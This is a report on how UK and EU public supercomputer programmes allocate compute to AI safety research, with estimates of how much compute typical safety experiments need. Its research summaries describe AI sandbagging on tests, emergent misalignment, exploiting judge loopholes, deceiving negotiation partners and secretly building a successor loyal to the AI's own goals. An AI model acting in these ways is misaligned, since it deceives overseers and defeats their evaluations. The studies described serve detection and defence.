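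None of the main calls since then has listed safety as a priority. In June 2025 the UK government opened a one-week call to university and public-sector groups for work on the biosciences, materials, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research, "especially embodied AI" (roughly, robotics). The government's next call, *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), invited proposals that November in materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology, and for AI systems that could eventually do science by themselves. AI Open Access kept nearly the same list in 2026.

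The NAIRR pilot also shifted from safe AI to AI for science over much the same period. In Britain, though, the government guaranteed AISI its own access in July 2025, and officials may have decided that the open calls no longer needed to cover safety. That would be a sensible division of labour if AISI shared its time widely with outside researchers. But a university group with a good alignment project would be worse off than in January 2025 if AISI kept nearly all of that time for itself.

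### How a safety proposal would score

A safety group could still have applied to AI Open Access. The UK government gave reviewers four criteria:

- fit with the priority areas, and credible research outcomes
- ambition, novelty, or an opportunity that would be impossible without AIRR
- previous use of GPUs, and evidence that progress depends on having more of them
- ethical considerations and how the team will manage them

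*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra early training could stop a language model from generalising bad behaviour it picks up later. Most of the team works at Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded research group. They got their time on Isambard-AI through AISI, but suppose they had applied to the open call instead.

The first criterion would be the difficult one to meet. The project has nothing to do with fusion, materials, medicine, biology or quantum technology, so it would have to apply under the sixth priority, "AI for scientific discovery". The call's loose definition of this priority includes the "development of novel algorithms and software tools" and the early development of AI products, and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. A new way to train a language model is a novel algorithm by any ordinary reading.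 According to the call, the Innovator route used to cover this area. That route was open to almost any kind of AI research.

A stricter reviewer could point out that the call opens by asking for projects that "accelerate AI-driven scientific discovery across the UK's priority domains". AI for Science had a similar heading in 2025, which UKRI used narrowly to mean new models and virtual systems for automated discovery. On that reading, a project about language models that give bad advice would be outside the call's scope, however good it was.

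The looser reading seems closer to the text, and the officials who first check each proposal for scope would probably let the project through. But it would start at a disadvantage, because the reviewers would still score its fit, and many of them would be materials scientists and biologists whose own proposals fitted perfectly.

A team could improve its chances by studying the same question in a laboratory setting. For example, it could train an AI system to plan chemistry experiments, give it a reason to hide failed results, and test ways to detect the concealment. This would be alignment research but also help with automated discovery, since nobody can use an AI scientist that fakes its data. Not every safety question can be studied this way, and the ones that can aren't necessarily the most important.

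O'Brien and colleagues would do better on the second criterion. They trained models with 30 billion, 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, which few groups outside the large AI companies could try without a public supercomputer. This would also help them on the third criterion, because they needed large models to test whether their method works at different sizes.

Other kinds of safety team might not meet this requirement. Many interpretability researchers study small models on a handful of GPUs, and some evaluation teams use only commercial models through a company's servers. Their work may be excellent, but they would struggle to show that it depends on "scaling up access to compute resource". The requirement is reasonable for applicants who want 50,000 GPU-hours or more, though it means the call favours the parts of safety research that most resemble ordinary model training.

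The fourth criterion could help or hurt safety researchers. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained models to give dangerous medical and financial advice so they could study bad behaviour. Safety researchers are used to explaining why this is necessary and how they will contain the results, but a fusion physicist reading such a plan for the first time might be alarmed.

A proposal like this would probably have reached the middle tier, or the top tier with sympathetic reviewers. A non-academic group like Geodesic might also have had to find matching funds because of the subsidy caps.

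### Companies and Sovereign AI

Safety start-ups can also seek compute through the Sovereign AI fund, which the UK government describes as a mix of investment, visas, research funding and access to supercomputers. Companies in the fund's portfolio can get up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that the London start-up Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model. That is 50 times the Gateway limit and worth about $2 million at the Lambda price. In the same deal, Sovereign AI's venture arm secured an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round.

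Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" as one of six focus areas for this compute. This is the closest any current route comes to a safety priority, and a company that sells tests or monitoring for AI systems would fit it well. Applicants must also be relevant to UK capability, have a path to growth, show technical quality and ambition, and need substantial compute. A firm with a product could meet all these criteria, but a nonprofit that gives its findings away doesn't have the kind of growth plan a venture fund wants.

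The first round has closed. Firms eligible for both Sovereign AI and AI Open Access must pick one, because officials won't consider the same applicant through both.

Sovereign AI also buys AI systems on the government's behalf, with up to £180 million available. One of its first four challenges is to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) safe enough for organisations to adopt. It covers ways to assess a specific agent's risk or reduce it through monitoring and controls. Companies doing this safety work are paid in money, which they can spend on staff as well as chips. But the intended customer is a security chief who wants to use agents soon, so the work will lean towards reliability and cyber security. Research on whether future systems might deceive their developers would be harder to fund this way.

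### AISI's own access

The UK government first promised AISI time on AIRR before either existed in its present form. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the new institute would "receive priority access" to AIRR. The Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became the institute, had received the same promise at the Bletchley summit.

Isambard-AI's designers seem to have planned for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to have more than a place at the front of the queue as its priority access. A diagram in Williams and Alam's slides shows how the machine's capacity would be managed. It lists AISI next to the government's allocation schemes and the "shares" of the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, where the machine stands. This suggests that AISI would have a fixed portion outside the competitive calls, as the host organisations do. The diagram doesn't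 give the size of any portion.

The promise became a guarantee in July 2025, when the UK government made a headline commitment in its *UK Compute Roadmap* to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. Ministers repeated the commitment in a statement to Parliament, but neither the roadmap nor the statement gave an amount. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, said of the allocations that "more detail is needed".

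Jason Gwartz of AISI writes in the draft programme for Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* that the institute has used Isambard "since the earliest Isambard AI pilots", and he calls it a critical part of the institute's safety research. AISI's uses range from everyday coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples).

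Another AISI talk on the programme covered research by Sid Black's team on sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on a test so that people underestimate it. The researchers set up a game between a red team and a blue team and tried ten detection methods. These methods may not catch sandbagging reliably, and the better ones require deep access to the model, which outside testers often don't have. A team running an open-weight model on Isambard-AI would have that access, because it could inspect and retrain the model as it liked.

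Three of the 17 research talks with abstracts in the main programme (18%) are in the session on AI security. Two are from AISI, and the third, by Yali Du of King's College London, is about how hundreds of AI agents behave when each can gain at the others' expense. That proportion is well above safety's share of conference papers, but it is poor evidence about GPU-hours, because organisers choose talks for variety and a talk about a small project counts the same as one about a huge training run.

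### Outside groups with time from AISI

AISI also passes on some of its access. O'Brien and colleagues state in their acknowledgments that their work was "made possible only by" AISI's support in granting access to Isambard-AI. This is fairly good evidence that the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, because they wrote it after the project and not in a bid for computing time. Acknowledgments tend to be generous, though, and Geodesic has a philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, that might have paid for some rented chips. Still, it seems unlikely that it would have paid for the same experiments at the same scale.

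Besides GPU time, the team needed OpenAI and Anthropic models to write training documents and grade the results, which it accessed with free credits from both companies.

How AISI chooses whom to help is less clear. One of the paper's seven authors, David Demitri Africa, works at AISI. He may have joined because AISI was already supporting the project, or the team may have got access because he was already collaborating with them. As Williams and Alam explain, each Isambard-AI project has a lead, a start and end date, and a fixed capacity, and the lead can invite people from other organisations to share it. An AISI researcher with a project could therefore bring in an outside team without a call for proposals, a review panel or a lottery.

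Getting compute through AISI has advantages for safety research. AISI's staff can judge whether an alignment experiment is worth running, which a random group of fellow applicants often can't, and nobody has to claim that the experiment will speed up the discovery of new materials. The staff can also act quickly. But access depends on knowing someone at AISI or working on something AISI already cares about. A researcher with an unfashionable idea, or one who thinks AISI's approach is mistaken, might do better with a lottery and review by fellow applicants.

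Outside researchers' access through AISI also differs from AISI's own use of the machine. The government subsidises outside research when it gives Geodesic free GPU-hours, but it is using its own computer when AISI's staff run an evaluation. Without Isambard-AI, it would probably have rented chips and done much of the same in-house work, since the Taskforce began with £100 million and the government planned in 2023 to maintain its 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade. AISI's in-house hours all count towards safety's share of the machine, but less of the work they support is likely to depend on having it.

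### How large could AISI's share be?

The 8 million hours in AI Open Access are about 17% of the 47.7 million that Isambard-AI could supply in a year if all its chips ran all the time. No supercomputer does that, so the real share is a little higher. At 90% availability, it would be 19%.

The open calls' allocations put only a loose limit on how much computing time was left for other uses. Innovator and AI for Science together offered 10 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel chips, for six-month projects that started at around the same time. The two machines could supply at most 28.3 million GPU-hours in six months, so the two calls accounted for about 35%. The remaining 65% had to cover Gateway, Rapid Access, Sovereign AI, AISI, the host organisations, maintenance and idle time, so AISI's share could have been very small or very large.

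For each possible AISI share of computing time, the last column below gives the tilt towards safety if no other safety project got any time. As before, 1 is neutral, and the range reflects the two estimates of safety's share of AI research (6.4% and 8.3%).

| AISI's share of Isambard-AI | GPU-hours a year | Chips running nonstop | Tilt from AISI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 million | 54 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
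| 5% | 2.4 million | 272 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 10% | 4.8 million | 545 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 20% | 9.5 million | 1,090 | 2.4 to 3.1 |

AISI would need between 350 and 450 of the 5,448 chips to make the UK neutral towards safety if safety projects got nothing through the open calls. An allocation of that size seems plausible for a body that has guaranteed access and does large training runs, but this is a guess. With 1% of the chips, AISI would have about as many hours as Cosine received, and the UK would be giving safety much less than its share of AI research unless the open calls made up the difference. With 20%, AISI alone would use more GPU-hours than the whole AI Open Access budget, and Isambard-AI would be among the largest public contributions to safety research anywhere.

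AISI would have to report both its total GPU-hours and how many of them it grants to groups like Geodesic to show how much compute reaches researchers outside government. If it had 10% of the machine and passed on a tenth of that, outsiders would get about 480,000 GPU-hours a year, close to a neutral share of the AI Open Access budget. If it passed on half, they would get 2.4 million, and the relationship with AISI would matter far more to safety researchers than any open call.

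The numbers should be easy to find. The access system already records a capacity for every project, and Williams and Alam's diagram includes "metering and reporting" among the machine's services. AISI may have good reasons to keep individual projects secret, especially those on weapons or cyberattacks, but publishing one annual total for its own use and another for outside groups would reveal very little.

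## Do the EU's AI factories set aside capacity for safety research?

None of the access routes in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) is for safety research. EuroHPC JU divides its supercomputer time by type of user. In June 2025, the policy allowed companies up to 30% of that time for AI work and AI projects in science up to 25%. An alignment project at a university therefore has to compete with other AI research for the science share.

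Both figures are ceilings and not earmarks. A ceiling of 25% guarantees scientists nothing, and only stops them from taking more.

### What an AI factory is

An AI factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI, plus a staff who train users, help them find and prepare data, and support companies that have never worked on such a machine. By June 2026 there were 19 AI factories in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). There were also 13 "antennas". The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) describes these as national support centres without a supercomputer of their own, whose users work remotely on a machine in another country.

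Each factory has its own priority sectors. Lithuania's factory favours cybersecurity, green energy, smart industry and digital health, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Services* lists life sciences, materials, autonomous systems and gaming for the MIMER factory. Cybersecurity is the sector closest to AI safety, and a project on stopping AI agents from hacking would probably fit there. Work on whether a model deceives its users does not obviously fit any of these sectors.

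The most powerful AI factory is built around JUPITER in Germany. It has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), which makes it more than four times the size of Isambard-AI. If all of it ran nonstop for a year, it would supply about 210 million GPU-hours.

EuroHPC JU allocates the EU's share of each machine's time, and the host countries allocate the rest. If the EU's share of JUPITER were half, or 105 million GPU-hours a year, and the 2025 ceilings applied to that machine alone, companies could use up to 32 million GPU-hours for AI, and scientists up to 26 million. If safety projects won 6.4 to 8.3% of the science share, in line with their share of conference papers, they would get 1.7 to 2.2 million GPU-hours. That amount, from JUPITER alone, would be more than three times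 the neutral share of the UK's AI Open Access call.

EuroHPC JU allocates the remaining 45% or more of its computing time through older routes for general supercomputing. A safety team with a very large experiment could apply through these, but peer review takes four to six months.

### Quick access for companies, slower access for scientists

AI projects can get computing time through four main routes. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a guide for users of the Finnish supercomputer, gives the allocation sizes and waiting times for companies. The length of each allocation comes from Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency.

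| Route | Who gets it free | Size | Wait | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups and other small or medium-sized firms | Limited | 2 working days | 1 to 3 months |
| Fast Lane | Same | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days | Up to 3 months |
| Large Scale | Same | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | Two deadlines a month, then expert review | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, research institutes, public bodies, firms in EU-funded research | A fixed amount | A deadline every two months, then a month of review | 6 months |

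Safety start-ups can get computing time free through Fast Lane, while larger companies have to pay. Fast Lane offers about 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 23 chips nonstop for three months, and applicants get an answer in less than a week. The UK's Rapid Access route offers at most 20,000 GPU-hours. Start-ups have to use the time for "innovation purposes", a condition that a firm building tests or monitoring tools for AI systems should easily meet.

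University researchers wait longer. A team that just misses a deadline waits two months for the next one and another month for the review. It then has six months to use its compute hours, whereas an earlier call from EuroHPC JU (2025) gave a year. Some machines may also be full. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, reports that Leonardo in Italy and MeluXina in Luxembourg were unavailable to the science call.

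Safety nonprofits can't use the industrial routes, which take applications only from industry, so they would have to qualify as research institutes and apply through the science call. A group that mainly runs experiments could probably qualify, but one that mainly trains people or writes about policy might not.

British groups may also apply, at least for the machines that EuroHPC JU acquired before 2020. EuroHPC JU's list of eligible countries for those machines includes the UK, Switzerland, Israel, Ukraine and others outside the EU, but not the United States. So a London team that loses UKRI's lottery can still apply for time on machines in Finland or Italy.

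Awards under the science call can be large. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, a page by a member of one winning team, reports an award of 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina over six months and values it at about $300,000. At four A100s per node, that is 240,000 GPU-hours, or about 120,000 H100-hours at the two-to-one rate used for NAIRR. This much compute would cost about $480,000 at the Lambda price, which few university safety groups could spend on one experiment.

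EuroHPC JU approves applications from EU-funded research projects without further evaluation and gives them priority. This may matter more to safety researchers than anything in the compute rules. If the EU's research programme gave a group of universities a grant to study deceptive AI, the group could get supercomputer time almost automatically. Without such a grant, it would compete for whatever time the EU-funded projects left. Safety's share of the science route therefore depends a good deal on earlier decisions by grant officials, in programmes with no direct connection to supercomputers.

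### Three criteria and a queue

Everyone else goes through a technical review and then a peer review. EuroHPC JU's 2025 call, the predecessor of the science call, listed three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation.

A team at a Dutch university might want to know how easily further training removes the safeguards from an open-weight model. They would fine-tune one model on 300 small datasets, some harmful and some harmless, and count how often each version still refuses dangerous requests.

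They should do well on excellence. The harmless datasets are a control, and 300 runs are enough to learn which features of a dataset cause the damage. A machine-learning researcher could judge this without knowing much about safety.

It is harder to predict how reviewers would judge the project's innovation and impact. The team could argue that European companies fine-tune open-weight models to build products and need to know whether the safeguards survive. But the project won't lead to a product. EuroHPC JU's stated aim for the AI factories is a "highly competitive and innovative AI ecosystem", and a reviewer who judged impact by that aim would probably prefer a start-up's new translation model.

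A reviewer could also question whether the team's project fits the call. According to Granted AI's copy, the science call is for research that relies on AI models "as part of their research workflow". That would cover a biologist who uses a model to predict how proteins fold, but the Dutch team is studying the model itself. A literal-minded reviewer might object that the project doesn't use AI to do science. The objection seems weak, because EuroHPC JU emphasises foundation models and "ethical" AI in the same call, but a careful applicant would answer it in the proposal.

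The team mostly controls its score for quality of implementation. EuroHPC JU has a separate Benchmark route for short tests, with results two weeks after each monthly deadline. The researchers could use it to time a single run. If that took 16 node-hours, 300 runs would take 4,800, and the reviewers could check the arithmetic. The reviewers might take points off if the team didn't explain who could access 300 versions of a model with weakened safeguards and when it would delete them.

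A high score may not help much, though. EuroHPC JU made awards under the 2025 call on a first-come, first-served basis. Presumably reviewers decided which proposals were good enough, and those proposals then got time in order of arrival until it ran out. If a machine has 500,000 node-hours free and each project needs 60,000, there is room for eight projects. If ten pass the review, the last two to arrive get nothing, even if one of them is the best of the ten.

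Such a queue favours teams that have applied before and have a proposal ready. It is also less useful than the UK's lotteries for measuring additionality, because teams near the front are likely to be better organised than those at the back and might have found other chips anyway.

### "Trustworthy" and "ethical"

EU officials often describe their approach to AI as trustworthy. The headline of EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls to Boost European Leadership* (2024) ends "in Trustworthy AI", but the word "trustworthy" doesn't appear in the body of the announcement, which is about competitiveness, support for start-ups, and the training of general-purpose models.

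In its action plan, the European Commission credits the EU's common safety rules, including the AI Act, with "ensuring AI is trustworthy and aligned with EU values". In this sense, a trustworthy system is mainly one that complies with the law, and "aligned" does not mean what safety researchers mean by it. A company could meet every requirement for a hiring tool, with good records and a human to check the decisions, and still not know whether the underlying model would hide something from its developers.

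Compliance creates some demand for safety work, since companies and regulators need tests they can rely on. A team that develops such tests might gain a few points for them under innovation and impact. But trustworthiness isn't one of the three criteria for computing time, and none of that time is reserved for it.

The word "ethical" matters slightly more, because EuroHPC JU uses it in the calls themselves. The 2025 call was for "ethical artificial intelligence, machine learning, and in general, data-intensive applications". An alignment project fits under ethical artificial intelligence, but nearly any project that uses a lot of data fits under data-intensive applications. Unlike the first NAIRR call, the EU's call doesn't rank its subjects, so a project unrelated to ethics is at no disadvantage.

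### Who has received the time

Some of the largest awards went to the winners of a competition for AI start-ups. Four language-technology firms shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI's *AI Grand Challenge winners*. The UK offered the same number of GPU-hours in its entire AI Open Access call. A fifth firm, the Spanish quantum-computing start-up Multiverse Computing, received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

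None of the five is a safety project in the narrow sense. Unbabel and Tilde, for example, work on translation. Only Textgain, a Belgian firm that analyses text for hate speech, might count under the broad definition. Hate speech is a social harm, though mostly one that people commit without any help from AI. If the four firms split their hours equally, Textgain got 2 million of the 8.8 million, or 23%. Safety's share of this competition is therefore zero by the narrow definition and either zero or 23% by the broad one, depending on whether Textgain counts.

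These awards are weak evidence about the access calls. The competition was for start-ups developing large AI models, so an interpretability group at a university would have had no reason to enter. Safety projects may well have won computing time through the science call since then.

To find out, someone would have to sort the science awards by subject and convert their node-hours into a common unit, as with NAIRR. EuroHPC JU should have good material for this, because every user has to submit a report after the project ends. Its 2024 rules for AI projects required the report within three months (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Final reports are better for sorting than titles because they describe what the team did with the machine.

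A 2026 EU funding call may also help. According to CORDIS, it asks the winning bidder to choose and collect common performance indicators for all the AI factories and antennas, to measure their effect on Europe's supercomputing and AI sectors. GPU-hours by research topic would be a natural indicator, and if safety were one of the topics, nobody would have to guess its share from competition winners.

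### Could the AI Office use these machines?

The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. It is the nearest EU counterpart to AISI, though unlike AISI it is a regulator. It is unclear whether the Office has anything like AISI's guaranteed time on Isambard-AI, but EuroHPC JU's access rules include some routes by which it might get computing time.

The simplest option is the science call, which is open to public authorities. A regulator that used it would have to wait for a deadline, submit its plans for peer review and perhaps lose its place to a team that applied a day earlier. The process takes one to three months, which is too slow for testing a new model within days of its release.

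The European Commission's action plan also mentions two exceptions to the normal process. EuroHPC JU can allocate time directly to strategic EU projects, and in emergencies and crises. The plan names these strategic projects:

- Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet
- the Human Brain Flagship
- the EU's centres of excellence in supercomputing
- the 1+ Million Genomes Initiative

None of these is about AI safety, but the list shows that EuroHPC JU can give computing time to a public project without a competition, so officials wouldn't need a new procedure for the AI Office. The crisis exception could cover an urgent test, such as one on an open-weight model that seemed able to help someone attack a power grid. It wouldn't cover the routine work of building and checking tests before a crisis.

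The AI Office would need these machines mainly for open-weight models, because it cannot run a closed model on public GPUs unless the company provides the weights.

### The gigafactories

The EU's next machines will be much larger. EuroHPC JU is choosing up to seven groups of companies to build "AI gigafactories", four medium-sized and three large. A medium-sized gigafactory must start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s and should later grow to at least 75,000. A large one must start with at least 40,000 and should later grow to at least 100,000. EU funding for the expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Bids are due on 12 November 2026.

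EuroHPC JU will score the bids in two parts. The first covers technical quality, impact and finances, and makes up half the final score. The other half is for the size of the site, the services on offer and the price of computing time. Multiplying out the weights in EuroHPC JU's call for tenders shows how much some of the criteria can contribute:

| Criterion | Largest share of final score |
|---|---|
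| Price of computing time | 25% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Number of chips | 12.5% |
| Ready-made AI services, including guardrails and audit tools | 6.25% |
| Benefit to the EU, including technological independence | 6% |
| Quality of service, including security and trustworthiness | 3% |

Trustworthiness comes under quality of service, which can earn a bidder up to 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical evaluation counts for 40% of the first part, which is half the total, so those 15 points make up 3% of the final score. They also cover user support, cybersecurity, the screening of foreign users, and having qualified staff in the EU run the core systems. In the tender, "trustworthy" mostly means that customers can rely on the site to protect their data from foreign governments and to follow EU law.

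The row on ready-made services comes closer to safety. Bidders get credit for AI guardrails, tools for safety compliance, and ways to audit a system against the AI Act. But these are products for customers, such as a town council that wants to run a chatbot safely, and the row's 6.25% also covers ordinary services such as access to preloaded models. Bidders get no specific credit for promising compute time to safety researchers.

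The EU and European governments will buy time on the gigafactories for public use. In the first stage, the EU will pay €100 million for each medium-sized site and €200 million for each large one, capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. European governments must at least match this, so public money could cover about a third of the equipment cost.

The public may get much less than a third of the machine's capacity. Suppose a medium-sized site receives €200 million over five years and charges €3 per H100-equivalent hour. The public would get 67 million hours, or about 13 million a year, which is 6% of what 25,000 chips could supply. At a large site with €400 million, the share would be nearly 8%. Halving the price would double these shares, which is one reason EuroHPC JU gives price so much weight.

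At €3 an hour, all seven sites together would provide about 133 million public GPU-hours a year, nearly three times what Isambard-AI could supply. Researchers won't get all of this, because EuroHPC JU plans to take 50% of the time at medium-sized sites and 40% at large ones as ready-made services, chiefly for public administrations and smaller firms. A safety team could use those services to query a model, but it would need lower-level access to train one or study its internals. About 75 million hours a year would offer that access, and a neutral share for safety would be 4.8 to 6.2 million of them.

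Public buyers can also ask a site to assign a large block of chips to a single job, such as training a big model. The operator has to do this only as far as possible, and by agreement. A safety project that needed thousands of chips at once would therefore need EuroHPC JU or a national government to request them, and the operator would need to have enough chips not in use by other customers.

None of this will help researchers soon, because the winning groups have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open their sites. If they signed in mid-2027, the last sites could open as late as the end of 2028.

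## How much compute does a safety experiment need?

An award of 10,000 GPU-hours would last some safety teams for years, while others would use it up halfway through one training run. The table shows how much compute a recent experiment of each main kind used, in each case on H100s or similar chips.

| Kind of experiment | Example | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Scoring 160 models on one benchmark | 30 |
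| Studying internals | Testing whether a model notices concepts planted in its activations | 75 |
| Fine-tuning | 993 short runs to bring out hidden behaviours in five models | 291 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17 runs, each on 16 GPUs for two days | 13,100 |
| Pretraining | One model with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch | 20,000 |

The order is loose, because a team can repeat a cheap experiment thousands of times.

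### Evaluating models and studying their internals

*RewardBench 2* (2025), the evaluation example, tests reward models, which score another model's answers during training. A test takes about 8 minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. Only part of the benchmark covers safety, but tests in dedicated safety work also need little compute. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), each test of one model on one benchmark took less than a GPU-hour.

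Some evaluations need far more compute because they need far more answers. *The Point of No Return* (2026) investigates where in its reasoning a model commits to deceiving someone, in settings such as a bluffing game and a car sale. The models generated about 91.5 billion tokens, which took roughly 24 GPUs six weeks. That is about 24,000 GPU-hours, more than the pretraining run in the table, though on slower chips.

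Studying a model's internals often requires no training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model with 32 billion parameters could detect concepts planted in its activations. The experiment tested nine concepts in 24 conditions, ten times each, for a total of 2,160 trials. These trials and a related analysis of misaligned models took about 75 GPU-hours, and smaller repeats on two models about twice the size took another 51.

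The whole project used about 600 GPU-hours, roughly 80% of them on early attempts and runs that never reached the paper. A team that requested only enough compute for its final experiments would probably run out.

Some interpretability researchers also train small extra networks. A transcoder, for example, imitates one layer of a model using features that are mostly inactive. Researchers hope that each active feature will represent something a person can understand. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) simplifies these features so that each is either on or off. Its experiments, including preliminary work, took about 600 A100-hours, equivalent to around 300 H100-hours.

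Part of this training may be unnecessary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that over half of the feature activity in the later layers of Google's Gemma models came from features that closely match single neurons, which are already in the model and need no extra training. Transcoders were still better at picking out narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases.

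### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the fine-tuning experiments here use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used it to study emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. A run on 4,100 examples took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200.

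The 993 runs in the table were even shorter, at 18 minutes on average. They come from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which is about helping auditors find a model's hidden tendencies before release. The researchers rented their chips and used about 541 GPU-hours in total, which would cost roughly $2,200 at the Lambda price.

Repetition can make such work compute-intensive. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ran about 10,000 experiments of just under an hour each. With failed and exploratory runs, the total was about 12,000 GPU-hours, more than a Gateway award, yet no experiment needed more than one chip. Work like this gains nothing from a supercomputer's fast links between chips, so any large collection of GPUs would do.

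By the formula for training FLOP, training a model takes three times as much computation per token as running it. The gap can be wider in practice. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) assumes a factor of nine in its cost estimate, because updating the parameters adds overhead and the chips run less efficiently during training. Its experiments took about 1,000 GPU-hours on A100s and the slower A40s, excluding preliminary work.

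In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a test or a judge scores them, and training shifts the model towards the answers that scored well. A team therefore needs compute to generate answers as well as to train on them, and often to run a second model as the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied how models learn to exploit flaws in an AI judge. Each main run generated about 77,000 answers (300 steps of 256) and took an average of 4.8 hours on one GPU. The project used about 242 GPU-hours.

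Reinforcement learning can take even less compute. Runs for *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) took 15 to 40 minutes on average, with an extra GPU for the judge. At the other extreme, the 17 *RewardBench 2* runs in the table took 768 GPU-hours each. That project used 55,000 GPU-hours in all, about 1,800 times the compute needed to evaluate its 160 models.

### The alignment pretraining study

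All of these projects can start with a model that someone else has pretrained. But a team that wants to know how the pretraining text affects behaviour may have to pretrain its own model. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model could learn from them that an AI is supposed to act this way, which would make it more likely to do so.

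Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea on Isambard-AI. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens: 500 billion of general web text, then 50 billion of longer or higher-quality text in a stage that developers call midtraining. The researchers compared four versions:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, including whatever it says about AI.
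- **Filtered:** the same sources without most of the text about AI. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web text, and the team put other documents in its place.
- **Misalignment:** ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI chooses a harmful or deceptive action.
- **Alignment:** ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI faces the same kind of choice and behaves well.

Language models wrote the extra documents, which included news articles, research papers and stories. To test the results, the team used 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The extra documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. The team held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to situations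 the documents didn't cover.

The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the rates after every version had the same post-training, which taught them to follow instructions and included ordinary safety examples.

| Version | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
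| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. The fall from 45% to 9% could partly reflect documents that nearly contain the answers, but the fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is harder to explain that way. Removing text about AI also helped, which is some evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made little difference, and none on the held-out questions.

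Post-training shrank the gap between the unfiltered and alignment versions from 36 percentage points to 22. It also left the misalignment version better behaved than the unfiltered one, the opposite of what the original idea predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may find it easier to correct bad behaviour that a model has already seen a lot of. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

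Better post-training might have much of the same effect. Without the team's alignment documents, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two openly developed models of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 17% and 15% of the time on the same questions. They differ from the study's models in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

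The study's limits come largely from its budget. Models this small can't handle long tasks with tools, so the researchers asked single-turn questions with two options, which measure what a model picks, not what it would do over hours of work. They chose to train several small models rather than fewer, more capable ones. They also kept post-training simple, partly because the design required most of the compute for pretraining.

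The team also could not afford to train each version several times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Their error bars therefore show variation across eight ways of presenting each question, not across training runs. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the main result before post-training. The team added the alignment documents at three different stages, with and without filtering, and all six versions chose the misaligned action at most 9% of the time. But luck could easily explain smaller differences, such as the rise from 45% to 51%, or the drop of 2 to 4 points that the alignment versions showed on tests of general ability.

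### Checking the 20,000 GPU-hours

Tice and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the training formula gives a way to check this:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Spread over 20,000 hours, that is 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 32% of an H100's peak. This is plausible, but the team measured 4.49 × 10^14, or 45%, and at that rate the run would take only about 14,000 hours. The 20,000 hours include post-training, which used too little text to explain the gap. More likely causes are interruptions, rounding, and the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which the formula leaves out.

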